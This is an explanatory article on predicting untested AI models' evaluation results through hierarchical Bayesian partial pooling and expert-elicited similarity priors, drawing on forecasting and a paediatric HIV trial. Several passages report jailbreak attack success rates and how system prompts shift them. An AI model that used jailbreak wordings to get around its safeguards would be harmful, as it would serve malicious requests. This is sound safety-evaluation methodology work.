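# Predicting evaluation results for untested AI models and deployment settings by partial pooling on expert-judged similarity

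## What an evaluation measures and why some results are missing

An AI evaluation is a fixed procedure that gives an AI system a set of tasks or prompts and scores what the system does. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run evaluations to learn what a system can do and how it behaves, and they use the results to decide whether to release it, where to allow it and what to guard against. Nobody runs every evaluation on every system, so anyone who needs a missing result must run the test or predict the outcome. One proposed method is to predict it from the results of systems that have already been tested, using experts' judgments of how closely each one resembles the untested system.

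Capability evaluations measure what a system can do. GPQA Diamond, a common one, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level knowledge. The score is the percentage of questions the system answers correctly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measured a score of 91.4% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

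Safety evaluations measure whether a system does things it should not. In many of them, testers send a model harmful requests and measure its attack success rate, the share of those requests it complies with, so a higher rate is worse. Testers often put the request in a jailbreak, a wording meant to get around the model's safeguards. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, reported that one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. Both figures describe the models' answers and don't measure whether a person could do harm with them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reserves the term "contextual" for evaluations that examine that question, for instance by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model.

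### A score is an estimate

CAISI reported GLM-5.2's score as 91.4 ± 2.0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the reasoning behind such margins. If the test's 198 questions are a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, another draw would have given a somewhat different score. This chance variation is sampling error, and the standard error (here 2.0) is its typical size. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the score, here roughly 87% to 95%, will contain the model's score on that whole population about 95% of the time. On the same test, CAISI reported 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 198 questions are barely enough to tell the three models apart.

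Smaller tests give much less precise results. CAISI's private set of malicious cyber requests has 30 prompts. A model that complied with six of them would have an attack success rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%. With 2,600 prompts, the interval would extend only about 1.5 percentage points either side of 20%. Even a large test can be less precise than it looks if its questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for this grouping. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, uses about 230 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions.

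NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all questions of that kind. A score can be an estimate of either, but the error bars are wider for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Someone who wants to know how a system will behave in use usually cares about generalized accuracy, which statisticians would call the system's "true value" on the evaluation.

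Some errors in evaluation results don't come from sampling. In many safety evaluations, a second language model reads the answers and decides which are harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions to one such grader. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, and across the models tested, most of the variation came from rewordings that kept the structure of the instructions the same. Adding test prompts would not shrink that range. Sensitivity to the grader also makes results from different laboratories harder to combine, since two models' scores may differ only because their graders did.

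### One model, several results

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training determines their values. A model version is one fixed set of weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data, which changes the weights and so produces a new version. A model family is a group of versions that one developer built in a similar way, often in several sizes.

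Whoever deploys a model version adds things around it, such as a system prompt or a scaffold. A system prompt is instructions that the model reads before anything the user writes. A scaffold is software that turns a chatbot into an agent by giving the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The deployment setting consists of the system prompt, the scaffold, the users and the language they write in. Every evaluation runs in some setting, even if it is a bare one, so the score measures the combination of version and setting.

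A model's evaluation results can depend heavily on the setting. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, under 100 different system prompts without changing its weights. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% under one prompt to 79.6% under another. A developer who had tested only the safest of these configurations would have badly underestimated the attack success rate of the most dangerous one.

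The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) By contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that swapping scaffolds changed a given model's pass rate by only 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest of those differences could have been due to chance. The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree in their ranking of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on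 websites, although the second estimate is very imprecise.

A better scaffold doesn't seem to add the same amount to every model, so one can't measure the bonus once and apply it everywhere. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 under a bare command-line scaffold and under OpenAI's Codex. With Codex, the full-size model's score rose from 50.5% to 54.7% and the smallest model's rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, which narrowed the gap between them from 13 points to under 3.

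Results can also change with details that most people would overlook. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only the calendar date that many models receive in their system prompt. Between two plausible dates, a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong, but the total score moved by only about 2 points because the switches mostly cancelled out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks the choice of company hosting the model as the biggest source of variation in results, especially for newly released open models, and describes hosts that cut answers short or return empty ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which provider served the model and with what settings.

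### Why results are missing

The obvious reason for missing results, at least for agents, is cost. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over its multimodal version cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model that *EarlyEval* (2026) lists. A single hard agentic task can use hundreds of dollars of computation, according to *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was still rising.

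Safety tests made up of single prompts are cheap by comparison, but the number of configurations to test is a problem. Helm and colleagues' full test has 2,622 prompts, so running it on all 82 models in their collection under 100 system prompts each would take about 21.5 million queries. One of their experiments used about 1.5 million queries and cost about $1,000. At that rate, the whole grid might cost about $14,000, which a government institute could easily afford. Covering every combination of ten languages and ten sets of tools would raise the cost to about $1.4 million, and the tests would have to be repeated whenever a developer released a new version. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan concludes that real-world conditions vary too much for exhaustive testing to be possible.

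Other results are missing because the model or the deployment setting is not yet available to test, and more money would not change that. An outside evaluator has to wait for the developer to grant access to a model, and a model still in training has no final weights. A hospital may have to choose a model for its appointment system before anyone has written the scaffold or the system prompt.

Even careful, well-equipped testers leave some results missing. CAISI's table of capability results for GLM-5.2 and four other models has 45 cells, one of which is empty because�it has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test of writing software exploits. CAISI inferred the same model's score on a set of hacking puzzles from a subset of the problems. Public score tables, which nobody fills in according to a plan, have a far larger share of empty cells.

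The evidence a forecaster has depends on which result is missing. Sometimes the model has no results at all, and the forecaster knows only what can be learned without running it: its developer, family and size, and what the developer has disclosed about its training. Sometimes the model has results on other evaluations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report on a Chinese model, concentrates on hacking ability, so a reader who wanted to know how readily Kimi K3 answers dangerous biology questions would have to infer it from scores on other tests. Sometimes a model that evaluators have already tested moves to a new setting. The forecaster can then start from its earlier result, but doesn't know how far the move will shift it. In the gemma experiment, changing the system prompt alone could shift the result a very long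 way.

### Priors, posteriors and logits

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a spread of probability over its possible values. The prior is the spread before seeing the data, and the posterior is the spread afterwards. Suppose an evaluator expects an attack success rate of about 20%, with as much confidence as if 4 of 20 earlier prompts had succeeded. A real test then gives 12 successes in 30 prompts, or 40%. The posterior centres on 16 out of 50, or 32%. It would be closer to 20% with a firmer prior, and closer to the test's success rate with a longer test.

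Percentages are awkward to do this kind of arithmetic on. They stop at 0 and 100, and a point is worth more near the ends than in the middle: going from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly matters. Statisticians therefore often convert a rate p to the logit scale,

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p / (1 − p) is the odds and ln is the natural logarithm. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal amounts. CAISI's charts of overall capability use a relative of it, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task, or about 2.3 logits. The scale also lets one compare effects from different tests, at least roughly. Opus 4.5's gain from a change of scaffold comes to about 0.4 logits. The distance between the safest and the least safe of the 100 gemma configurations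 is 2.6, a fourteenfold difference in the odds of compliance (though that is the widest gap among a hundred configurations, and the Opus figure compares only two).

### The proposal and the condition it depends on

The proposed method predicts a missing result for one system or setting (the target) from the results of others (the sources). Experts study what is known about the target and judge how far its true value is likely to lie from that of each source. An analyst turns those judgements into a prior that makes a large difference unlikely where the experts see a close likeness and allows one where they don't. A hierarchical model, in which every system has its own true value and these values share a common distribution, then combines the prior with the sources' scores. The model produces a range of probable results for the target, and the closest sources influence that range most. UK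 AISI already uses hierarchical Bayesian models to analyse the results of completed tests, and mentions prediction across related tasks as a possible extension. No published study appears to have pooled AI evaluation results on expert-judged similarity, so the case for doing so has to come from medicine, forecasting and other work on measuring AI.

Experts may not be able to supply similarity judgements good enough to pool on. The judgements would have to be stable, so that two experts, or one expert on two occasions, gave much the same answer. They would also have to be accurate, so that systems judged similar had similar results. Chan allows that people may turn out to be poor at predicting evaluation results in general, and the cases above would be hard for anyone to judge. The 100 gemma configurations share all their weights, and an expert who went by the model's name would judge them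 similar, yet their attack success rates cover more than half the possible range. Two runs that differ only in the date also look nearly identical, and their overall scores nearly are. An expert would have to know, before any test, which of these small changes would barely affect the overall score.

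## How partial pooling predicts a group that has no data

A hierarchical model estimates the same quantity for several related groups, such as schools, hospitals or AI models, and can also predict it for a group with no data. It doesn't need an expert to say which groups are alike, so its prediction is the baseline that similarity judgements would have to improve on.

Suppose an evaluator has sent the same harmful prompts to four AI models and found attack success rates of about 7%, 10%, 13% and 18%. On the logit scale, these rates are −2.6, −2.2, −1.9 and −1.5, each with a standard error of 0.17, roughly what a few hundred prompts would give. The evaluator wants to predict the rate for a fifth, untested model.

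No pooling estimates each model's rate from its own prompts alone, so it gives no prediction for the untested fifth model. Complete pooling assumes that all the models share one true rate. The four results average −2.05, or about 11%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 13%, and the evaluator would predict the same for the fifth model. That interval is far too narrow for predicting a new model, because two of the four tested models lie outside it. Partial pooling assumes that each model has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution. The tested models' scores then give some information about every other model, and how much depends on how widely the true rates vary.

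### The model and the shrinkage weight

The simplest hierarchical model has two lines:

y_j | θ_j ~ Normal(θ_j, σ_j²)

θ_j | μ, τ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", and the vertical bar means "given". In the upper line, the measured score y_j of group j scatters around the group's true value θ_j with standard error σ_j. In the lower line, the groups' true values scatter around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, the between-group spread. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, and letting it grow without limit gives no pooling.

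Suppose for the moment that the evaluator knows μ and τ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, and the logarithm of their product, leaving out constants, is

−(y_j − θ_j)² / 2σ_j² − (θ_j − μ)² / 2τ².

This is a quadratic in θ_j, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Its mean is at the peak, where the slope is zero:

(y_j − θ_j) / σ_j² = (θ_j − μ) / τ².

Solving for θ_j gives

posterior mean of θ_j = w_j y_j + (1 − w_j) μ, where w_j = τ² / (τ² + σ_j²).

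The weight w_j determines shrinkage, which is how far the estimate moves from the group's own score towards the mean. If τ is 0.43 and σ_j is 0.17, the weight is 0.87, and the estimate for the least safe of the four models drops only from 18% to 17%. An estimate from a short test shrinks much more. A model that complied with 6 of 30 prompts has a raw rate of 20% and a standard error of 0.46 on the logit scale, so its weight is 0.47 and its estimate falls to about 15%.

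Lindley and Smith gave this formula in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, read to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1971, but with the average score in place of μ, since μ is usually unknown. They also offered an argument for statisticians who disliked Bayesian methods. Although shrinkage biases each estimate, it usually reduces the average squared error across the groups, and they found that this was very likely with as few as four groups. Shrinkage can still make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual, such as an AI model with an exceptionally high attack success rate, which is the kind of group an evaluator would least like to shrink.

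### The range for an untested model

The fifth model has no score to shrink, so the evaluator has only the common distribution to go on. With μ and τ known exactly, the prediction would be Normal(μ, τ²). In practice μ is uncertain too. If J groups have equally precise scores and the prior on μ is flat, the predictive distribution of the new group's true value is

θ_new | y, τ ~ Normal( ȳ, τ² + (τ² + σ²) / J ),

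where ȳ is the average score. The fraction is the uncertainty about the mean, and it shrinks as evaluators test more groups. Longer tests reduce σ², which is only a part of that fraction. Neither affects the τ² in front of it. The standard deviation of the prediction therefore can't fall below τ, however many prompts the tested groups answered.

To calculate the prediction, the evaluator needs a value for τ. The four scores have a variance of 0.217. Sampling error accounts for about 0.029 of it (the square of 0.17), which leaves 0.188 for real differences between the models. The square root of 0.188 gives an estimate for τ of 0.43. With this value, the prediction for the fifth model has a mean of −2.05 and a standard deviation of 0.49. In percentages, the central estimate is 11%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 25%.

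Testing each of the four models on a million prompts would cut the standard deviation only from 0.49 to 0.48, and the range would still be about 5% to 25%. Testing an unlimited number of models with the same spread would cut the standard deviation to 0.43, for a range of 5% to 23%.

At a rate of 11%, testing the fifth model directly on about 40 prompts gives a standard error of 0.49, so predicting its result from the other four is about as precise as that test. Even unlimited testing of unlimited other models would only match a direct test of about 53 prompts. When a prompt costs a fraction of a cent and the model is available, an evaluator should run the test. Prediction is more attractive when each task costs hundreds of dollars or only the developer has access to the model.

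### Exchangeability

The model's lower line treats the fifth AI model as one more draw from the distribution that produced the other four. To accept this, an evaluator has to judge that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change what the evaluator believes about them before seeing data. The idea is Bruno de Finetti's, and his *La prévision* (1937) set out its main consequence. Someone who regards an unlimited series of observations as exchangeable has beliefs of the same form as someone who thinks the observations are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. So an evaluator who has no information that tells the AI models apart can accept the lower line without believing that anything literally draws them at random.

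Lindley and Smith applied the idea to the true values of groups. In their example, the groups are varieties of a crop in a field trial, and exchangeability requires having the same opinion about variety 7 as about variety 4, "and similarly for pairs, triplets and so on". The condition on pairs matters for predicting evaluation results because an evaluator who thinks that models 1 and 2 are probably closer to each other than models 1 and 3 doesn't regard the three as exchangeable, even with no view about which is safest. The standard teaching example, a study of coaching for the SAT college admission test in eight schools, depends on the same condition. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, a tutorial on the example, justifies pooling on the ground that nobody had a prior reason to think some of the coaching programmes were more similar in effect than others.

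Exchangeable groups can differ widely. Eight AI models the evaluator knows nothing about are exchangeable even if their attack success rates turn out to range from 1% to 90%. The estimate of τ would then be large, and the predicted range for a ninth model would be very wide.

Lindley and Smith insisted that an analyst check the exchangeability assumption before using estimates that depend on it. If some crop varieties were controls and the rest experimental, they would treat the varieties as exchangeable within each class but not across the two. An evaluator with three ordinary chat models and one fine-tuned to stop refusing requests faces the same problem. Lindley and Smith also excluded cases where the analyst knows the order of the true values in advance, as an evaluator might for the capability scores of a small, a medium and a large model from one family. Splitting the groups into classes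 solves the problem of mixing different kinds of groups, but it leaves fewer groups in each class.

The untested model also has to be exchangeable with the tested ones. This is often doubtful, because evaluators choose which models to test and developers choose which to make available. If a developer withholds a model because its safety training went badly, results from the models that outsiders have tested will predict its results poorly.

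### Why a few groups say little about τ

The range of 5% to 25% is based on a between-group spread, τ, of exactly 0.43, but four models give only a rough estimate of τ. A standard 95% confidence interval from these four scores runs from 0.20 to 1.7. If τ were 0.20, the fifth model's rate would probably be between 7% and 17%, but if τ were 1.7, the rate could be almost anything below 85%. Longer tests would help little, because the uncertainty comes from having only four models.

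The estimate of τ can be zero, which happens when the scores vary no more than they would from sampling error alone. If the true spread were 0.17, the same as the standard error, four models would give an estimate of zero about a third of the time. The result would be complete pooling, with a very narrow prediction for the fifth model. Gelman (2011) describes a prior that prevents this by having zero density at τ = 0, which keeps the estimate positive. *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* (Chung, Gelman and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar problem in hierarchical models where several coefficients vary between groups. When there are few groups, the estimated covariance matrix is often degenerate; for example, some variances may be zero or some correlations perfect.

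A fully Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior and averages the prediction over all plausible values of τ. When there are few groups, the choice of prior has a large effect. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends a uniform prior on τ in general, but a half-t prior when the number of groups is small. The half-t is the right half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so it makes very large values of τ unlikely without excluding them. The half-normal is similar but has thinner tails. The table applies several priors to the same four scores.

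| Assumption about τ | 95% range for the fifth model's attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.43 | 5% to 25% |
| Half-normal prior with scale 0.1 (τ probably below 0.2) | 7% to 17% |
| Half-normal prior with scale 0.5 (τ probably below 1) | 4% to 30% |
| Uniform prior | 1% to 65% |

The course text *Hierarchical Models and Partial Pooling* states that the amount of pulling towards the overall pattern "is learned from the data". This is a fair description when there are fifty groups, but with four, the analyst's prior also has a large influence. That influence matters because an upper limit of 17% might lead to a different decision about releasing a model than one of 65%. With only two groups, a uniform prior doesn't produce a usable posterior.

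An analyst can estimate τ better by using data from other evaluations. Results for thirty other models on a similar safety test, for example, would show how much attack success rates usually vary between models. This replaces a judgement about τ with a judgement that the other test is similar enough.

### Letting similarity differ from pair to pair

So far every tested model has counted equally towards the prediction. Suppose experts believe that the fifth model closely resembles the least safe of the four. They no longer regard the models as exchangeable, and the hierarchical model has to change. The usual way to change it is to replace the lower line with a joint distribution for all the true values:

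θ ~ Normal( μ1, τ²K ).

Here θ is the list of true values, 1 is a list of ones, and K is a table with one row and one column for each system. The entry k_ij is the correlation between the true values of systems i and j. It is 1 on the diagonal, near 1 for two systems that the experts think are very similar, and 0 for two systems if knowing one's score doesn't help predict the other's once μ is known.

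A standard result about normal distributions gives the prediction for the target. Let k* be the list of its similarities to the sources, K_s the table of similarities among the sources, and S a table with the squared standard errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For given values of μ and τ,

mean = μ + τ² k*ᵀ (τ²K_s + S)⁻¹ (y − μ1)

variance = τ² − τ⁴ k*ᵀ (τ²K_s + S)⁻¹ k*.

The predicted mean starts at μ and moves toward the scores of similar sources. A source with a noisy score moves it less. The inverse matrix also accounts for overlap between sources, so two near-copies of one model count for little more than one. The variance is τ² minus a term that depends on the similarity judgements, so the prediction's standard deviation can now be smaller than τ.

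The judged similarity has to be high to narrow the prediction much. With a single, perfectly measured source at similarity k, the prediction has mean μ + k(θ₁ − μ) and standard deviation τ√(1 − k²). A similarity of 0.5 therefore gives a standard deviation only 13% smaller than τ, and it takes a similarity of 0.87 to reach half of τ.

In the running example, suppose the experts put the fifth model's similarity to the least safe model at 0.9 and its similarity to each of the others at zero, and that the four source models are unrelated to one another. With μ kept at −2.05 and τ at 0.43, this judgement raises the central estimate from 11% to about 16% and changes the 95% range from 5%–23% to 11%–24%. If the experts were wrong and the fifth model were in fact unrelated to the least safe one, the new range would contain its true rate only about half the time.

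The entries of K must also be consistent with one another. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the similarity of A and C must be at least 0.62. Experts who judge one pair at a time can easily give similarities that no joint distribution could have. They may also find it unnatural to express their views as correlations. They can instead judge the difference spread σ_δ, the standard deviation of the difference between two true values, which in this model equals τ√(2(1 − k)).

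Analysts can instead describe what the groups have in common with group-level predictors, which are measured facts about each group. The mean μ gives way to a regression:

θ_j = β₀ + β₁x_j + u_j, with u_j ~ Normal(0, τ²).

For AI models, x_j might be the amount of computation used in training or a marker for the developer. Two models with the same value of x_j get the same expected score, and τ now measures only the differences that the predictor doesn't explain. Lindley and Smith covered both approaches in one theorem, which allows any linear structure for the mean of the true values and any covariance matrix around that mean. So an analyst can use a predictor and a similarity matrix together.

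The advantage of predictors is that the data determine how much each one matters. If models from the same developer don't behave alike, the coefficient for developer will tend to be small. But estimating a coefficient takes many groups, and four models would barely be enough for one. A similarity matrix can work with very few groups because its information comes from expert judgment, but for the same reason the data can do little to correct it.

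Statisticians who use such matrices usually get the similarities from something measurable. *Bayesian Predictive Inference for Multiple Series with Correlated Spatial Priors* (Olayinka and Nandram, 2026) forecasts a separate series for each of several areas, using a prior that shares information between neighbouring areas, and reports that this improves the forecasts. A map shows which areas are neighbours, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI models.

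### How well pooling has worked for related time series

Forecasters have tested pooling on real data for decades, mostly on sets of economic series that move in similar ways. *Bayesian Forecasting for Seemingly Unrelated Time Series* (Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula, 1993) used fifteen years of data to forecast income tax revenue for forty school districts in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It compared a method that forecast each district separately with one that added a hierarchical model to pool information across districts. The pooled forecasts were more accurate, especially for districts with shorter histories, for districts whose revenue was more sensitive to the economic cycle, and for forecasts further ahead.

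The result for short histories is encouraging for predicting untested AI models, which have no history. But all forty districts had some data of their own, and all were the same kind of local government, collecting the same tax in one county.

In *Forecasting Related Time Series*, Müller and Watson (2025) forecast monthly employment growth in 50 US states, industrial production in 16 European countries and inflation in 17 sectors of the US economy. Their benchmark regressed each series separately on its own past twelve months. They then added features one at a time to isolate the effect of pooling. Their separate Bayesian forecasts pull each series' coefficients towards zero by a fixed amount. The hierarchical version pulls them towards a common value, with a strength set partly by the data. The table shows the typical forecast error (the root mean squared error) as a fraction of the benchmark's,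 for forecasts one, three and six months ahead. Figures below 1 are improvements.

| Data | Separate Bayesian forecasts | With hierarchical priors | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, US states | 0.97, 0.99, 1.02 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Industrial production, Europe | 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 |
| Inflation, US sectors | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.98, 1.01 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 |

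Hierarchical priors reduced the error for the states by 2 to 6 percentage points, made no visible difference for the European countries, and made the longer inflation forecasts slightly worse. This is plausibly because the states have similar economies, while the prices of petrol, rent and medical care follow different patterns. There were also three times as many states as countries or sectors. The full model did better than the benchmark everywhere, but much of its further gain for employment and industrial production came from a common factor, which is a movement shared by all the series.

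Pooling improved the forecast range more than the central forecast, at least for the states. Müller and Watson scored how well each method placed the 5% quantile, the level that growth should fall below one time in twenty. Six months ahead, the separate Bayesian forecasts were 8% worse than the benchmark on this measure, and the hierarchical ones were 11% better. For Europe and for inflation, hierarchical priors again changed almost nothing. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how bad an untested model might be would care more about the range than the central forecast.

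In a later talk, Müller and Watson concluded that hierarchical models help, and listed as an open question why the forecasts explain so little of the variation in the series. They had published the work by June 2026, and the abstract of *Forecasting Related Time Series* (2026) calls the results "encouraging". That is about right, since pooling made modest improvements when the groups really were alike and had little effect or did slight harm when they weren't. Unlike an untested AI model, though, every series in these studies had a long record of its own that could outweigh a bad prior.

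### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Most hierarchical analyses of AI evaluations use pooling to improve the estimates for AI models that evaluators have already tested. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) treats the number of correct answers on each task as binomial and assumes that an AI model's accuracies on different tasks come from a common distribution. Each AI model has its own distribution, so one AI model's results don't affect the estimates for another.

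They say that prior information about performance can be hard to elicit, and one of their examples shows how much a confident prior can affect the result. They simulate two AI models on three tasks. The models do equally well on two large tasks, and on a small one of 200 questions model B gets 115 right to model A's 100. A conventional 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, while the Bayesian interval excludes it and correctly favours B. But the priors already more or less contained this answer, since they were centred on accuracies of 52.5% for B and 50% for A, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions.

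HiBayES, a more general framework from UK AISI, supports hierarchical models with several levels, such as AI models, domains within each AI model and benchmarks within each domain. It models counts of right and wrong answers on the logit scale, so it does not need to assume that scores are normally distributed. UK AISI says it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

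In the simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated accuracy of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Combining all the questions would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score only because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. This is a much better summary, because results from two domains provide little evidence about how the system would do in a third.

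In another example, UK AISI ran GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, on four AI models with up to four levels of reasoning effort and ten attempts at each task. On most tasks the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model predicts more tasks with results in between, and a version that gives each task its own probability of success fitted much better. Ten attempts at a task that an agent always fails give hardly more information for predicting new results than one attempt. An analyst who counted all 11,650 attempts as independent evidence would therefore be far too confident about how the agents would do on new tasks.

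UK AISI's examples don't test its claim that partial pooling lets evaluators generalise with more confidence to new contexts, including real-world deployment. In them, UK AISI compares statistical models using a criterion called WAIC, which here estimates how well each one would predict further answers from the AI models already in the data. It doesn't leave out an AI model or a deployment setting in any example and then try to predict its score.

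An analyst could predict results for an untested AI model by drawing a new model from the fitted distribution of AI models, as for the fifth model above. But the examples contain only two or four AI models, so the prediction would depend heavily on the prior for the between-group spread. UK AISI uses a half-normal prior for the spread between AI models, with scale 0.1 in one example and 0.5 in another. For the made-up fifth model, these two priors gave ranges of 7% to 17% and 4% to 30%. The choice matters much less for the tested systems, because each has hundreds or thousands of answers.

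UK AISI suggests, as an idea for future work, that evaluators might use one model's capabilities to predict those of another "from the same developer or family, before the second model is tested". Elsewhere it suggests that experience with a family could inform the prior. It doesn't say how an analyst should judge the similarity between two models in a family.

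## How expert judgements of similarity become a prior

Medical statisticians have worked out how to turn a judgement of similarity into a number that a Bayesian model can use. They need this number when a trial has many older patients but very few infants, and they want the older patients' results to count partly towards the estimate for infants. The fullest worked example comes from ODYSSEY, a trial of HIV treatment in children that compared dolutegravir-based drug combinations with the standard treatments of the time. Its main outcome was the share of children whose treatment failed within 96 weeks.

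The ODYSSEY trial enrolled 707 children who weighed at least 14 kg and then 85 who weighed less, most of them under three years old. The investigators wanted to rule out that dolutegravir's failure rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of standard treatment. The data from the 85 younger children alone gave them about a 20% chance of doing so. An ordinary hierarchical model would not have helped, because two groups are too few to estimate a between-group spread. *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* (Turner, Turkova and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team instead asked clinicians how far the drug's effect in the younger children was likely to differ from its effect in the older ones. Statisticians call this elicitation, a structured procedure for turning an expert's judgement into a probability distribution.

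### One parameter for similarity

Let θ₀ be the true effect of dolutegravir in the older children and θ₁ its true effect in the younger ones. Each effect is dolutegravir's failure rate minus that of standard treatment, so a negative number favours dolutegravir. The trial gives estimates y₀ and y₁ of these effects, with standard errors σ₀ and σ₁. The model links the two effects by

θ₁ = θ₀ + δ, with δ ~ Normal(0, σ_δ²).

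Here δ is the difference between the groups, and σ_δ is the difference spread. If σ_δ is zero, the analysis treats the two groups as one. If σ_δ is very large, the older children's results have almost no effect on the estimate for the other group. The prior on θ₀ is nearly flat, so no opinion about the drug itself enters the analysis.

A prior that centres a new group's parameter on an old group's in this way is a commensurate prior. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out the same structure for response rates on the logit scale, which is the form an AI evaluator would need. (It writes the control on borrowing as τ, but that τ is a precision, so a larger value means more borrowing.)

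The older children's estimate y₀ can miss θ₁ for two reasons, sampling error and δ. As an estimate of θ₁ it therefore has variance σ₀² + σ_δ², while y₁ has variance σ₁². Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the older children a share of

w₀ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₀² + σ_δ²).

The team planned for 700 older and 80 younger children and a failure rate of 18%. That makes σ₀ about 2.9 percentage points and σ₁ about 8.6. If σ_δ is zero, the older children get 90% of the weight, which is their share of the sample. They get 78% if σ_δ is 3.6 points and about 40% if it is 10 points.

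### Three questions for thirteen clinicians

Nobody can observe δ, and people are poor at stating standard deviations directly, so Turner and colleagues asked about something more familiar. After a pilot with five experts, they settled on three questions. They put these to thirteen paediatric HIV clinicians, twelve in person and one by telephone, in May 2019, before anyone had seen results from either group.

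The clinician was first asked to imagine a trial in older children, so large that sampling error had vanished, in which dolutegravir cut the failure rate by 5 percentage points, from 18% to 13%. The clinician then gave two limits for the true difference in younger children, one surprisingly favourable to dolutegravir and one surprisingly unfavourable, and said how probable it was that the truth lay between them, if necessary by placing 100 counters inside or outside the range. The imaginary trial was that large so that the answer would reflect only doubt about δ. A clinician who also allowed for sampling error would be counting σ₀ twice.

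The second question was the same, except that the two treatments had done equally well in the older children. The clinicians found it the hardest of the three, because they struggled to imagine the failure rates being exactly equal.

For the third question, each clinician chose a weight for the older children's data. The interviewer explained that weighting by sample size alone would give those data about 90%, and that 0% would mean ignoring them. A spreadsheet showed the range each weight implied for the younger children, so the clinicians could compare it with their earlier answers before deciding.

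To compare answers, Turner and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each range. For a range from a to b that the expert believes has probability p of containing the truth, the mean is the midpoint and the standard deviation is

σ = (b − a) / ( 2 Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2) ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 1.64 for p = 90% and 1.96 for p = 95%. The stated probability matters as much as the range. The clinicians' probabilities ran from 60% to 98%, with a median of 90%. A range from −12% to 2% would give a standard deviation of 3.0 points at 98% confidence and 8.3 points at 60%. In the weight formula, those values correspond to giving the older children 81% or 49%.

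The median weight was 78%, and half the clinicians gave weights between 75% and 84%. If dolutegravir's true effect in the older children were −5%, the median weight would imply a 95% range of −12% to 2% for its effect in the younger children, or a σ_δ of about 3.6 percentage points.

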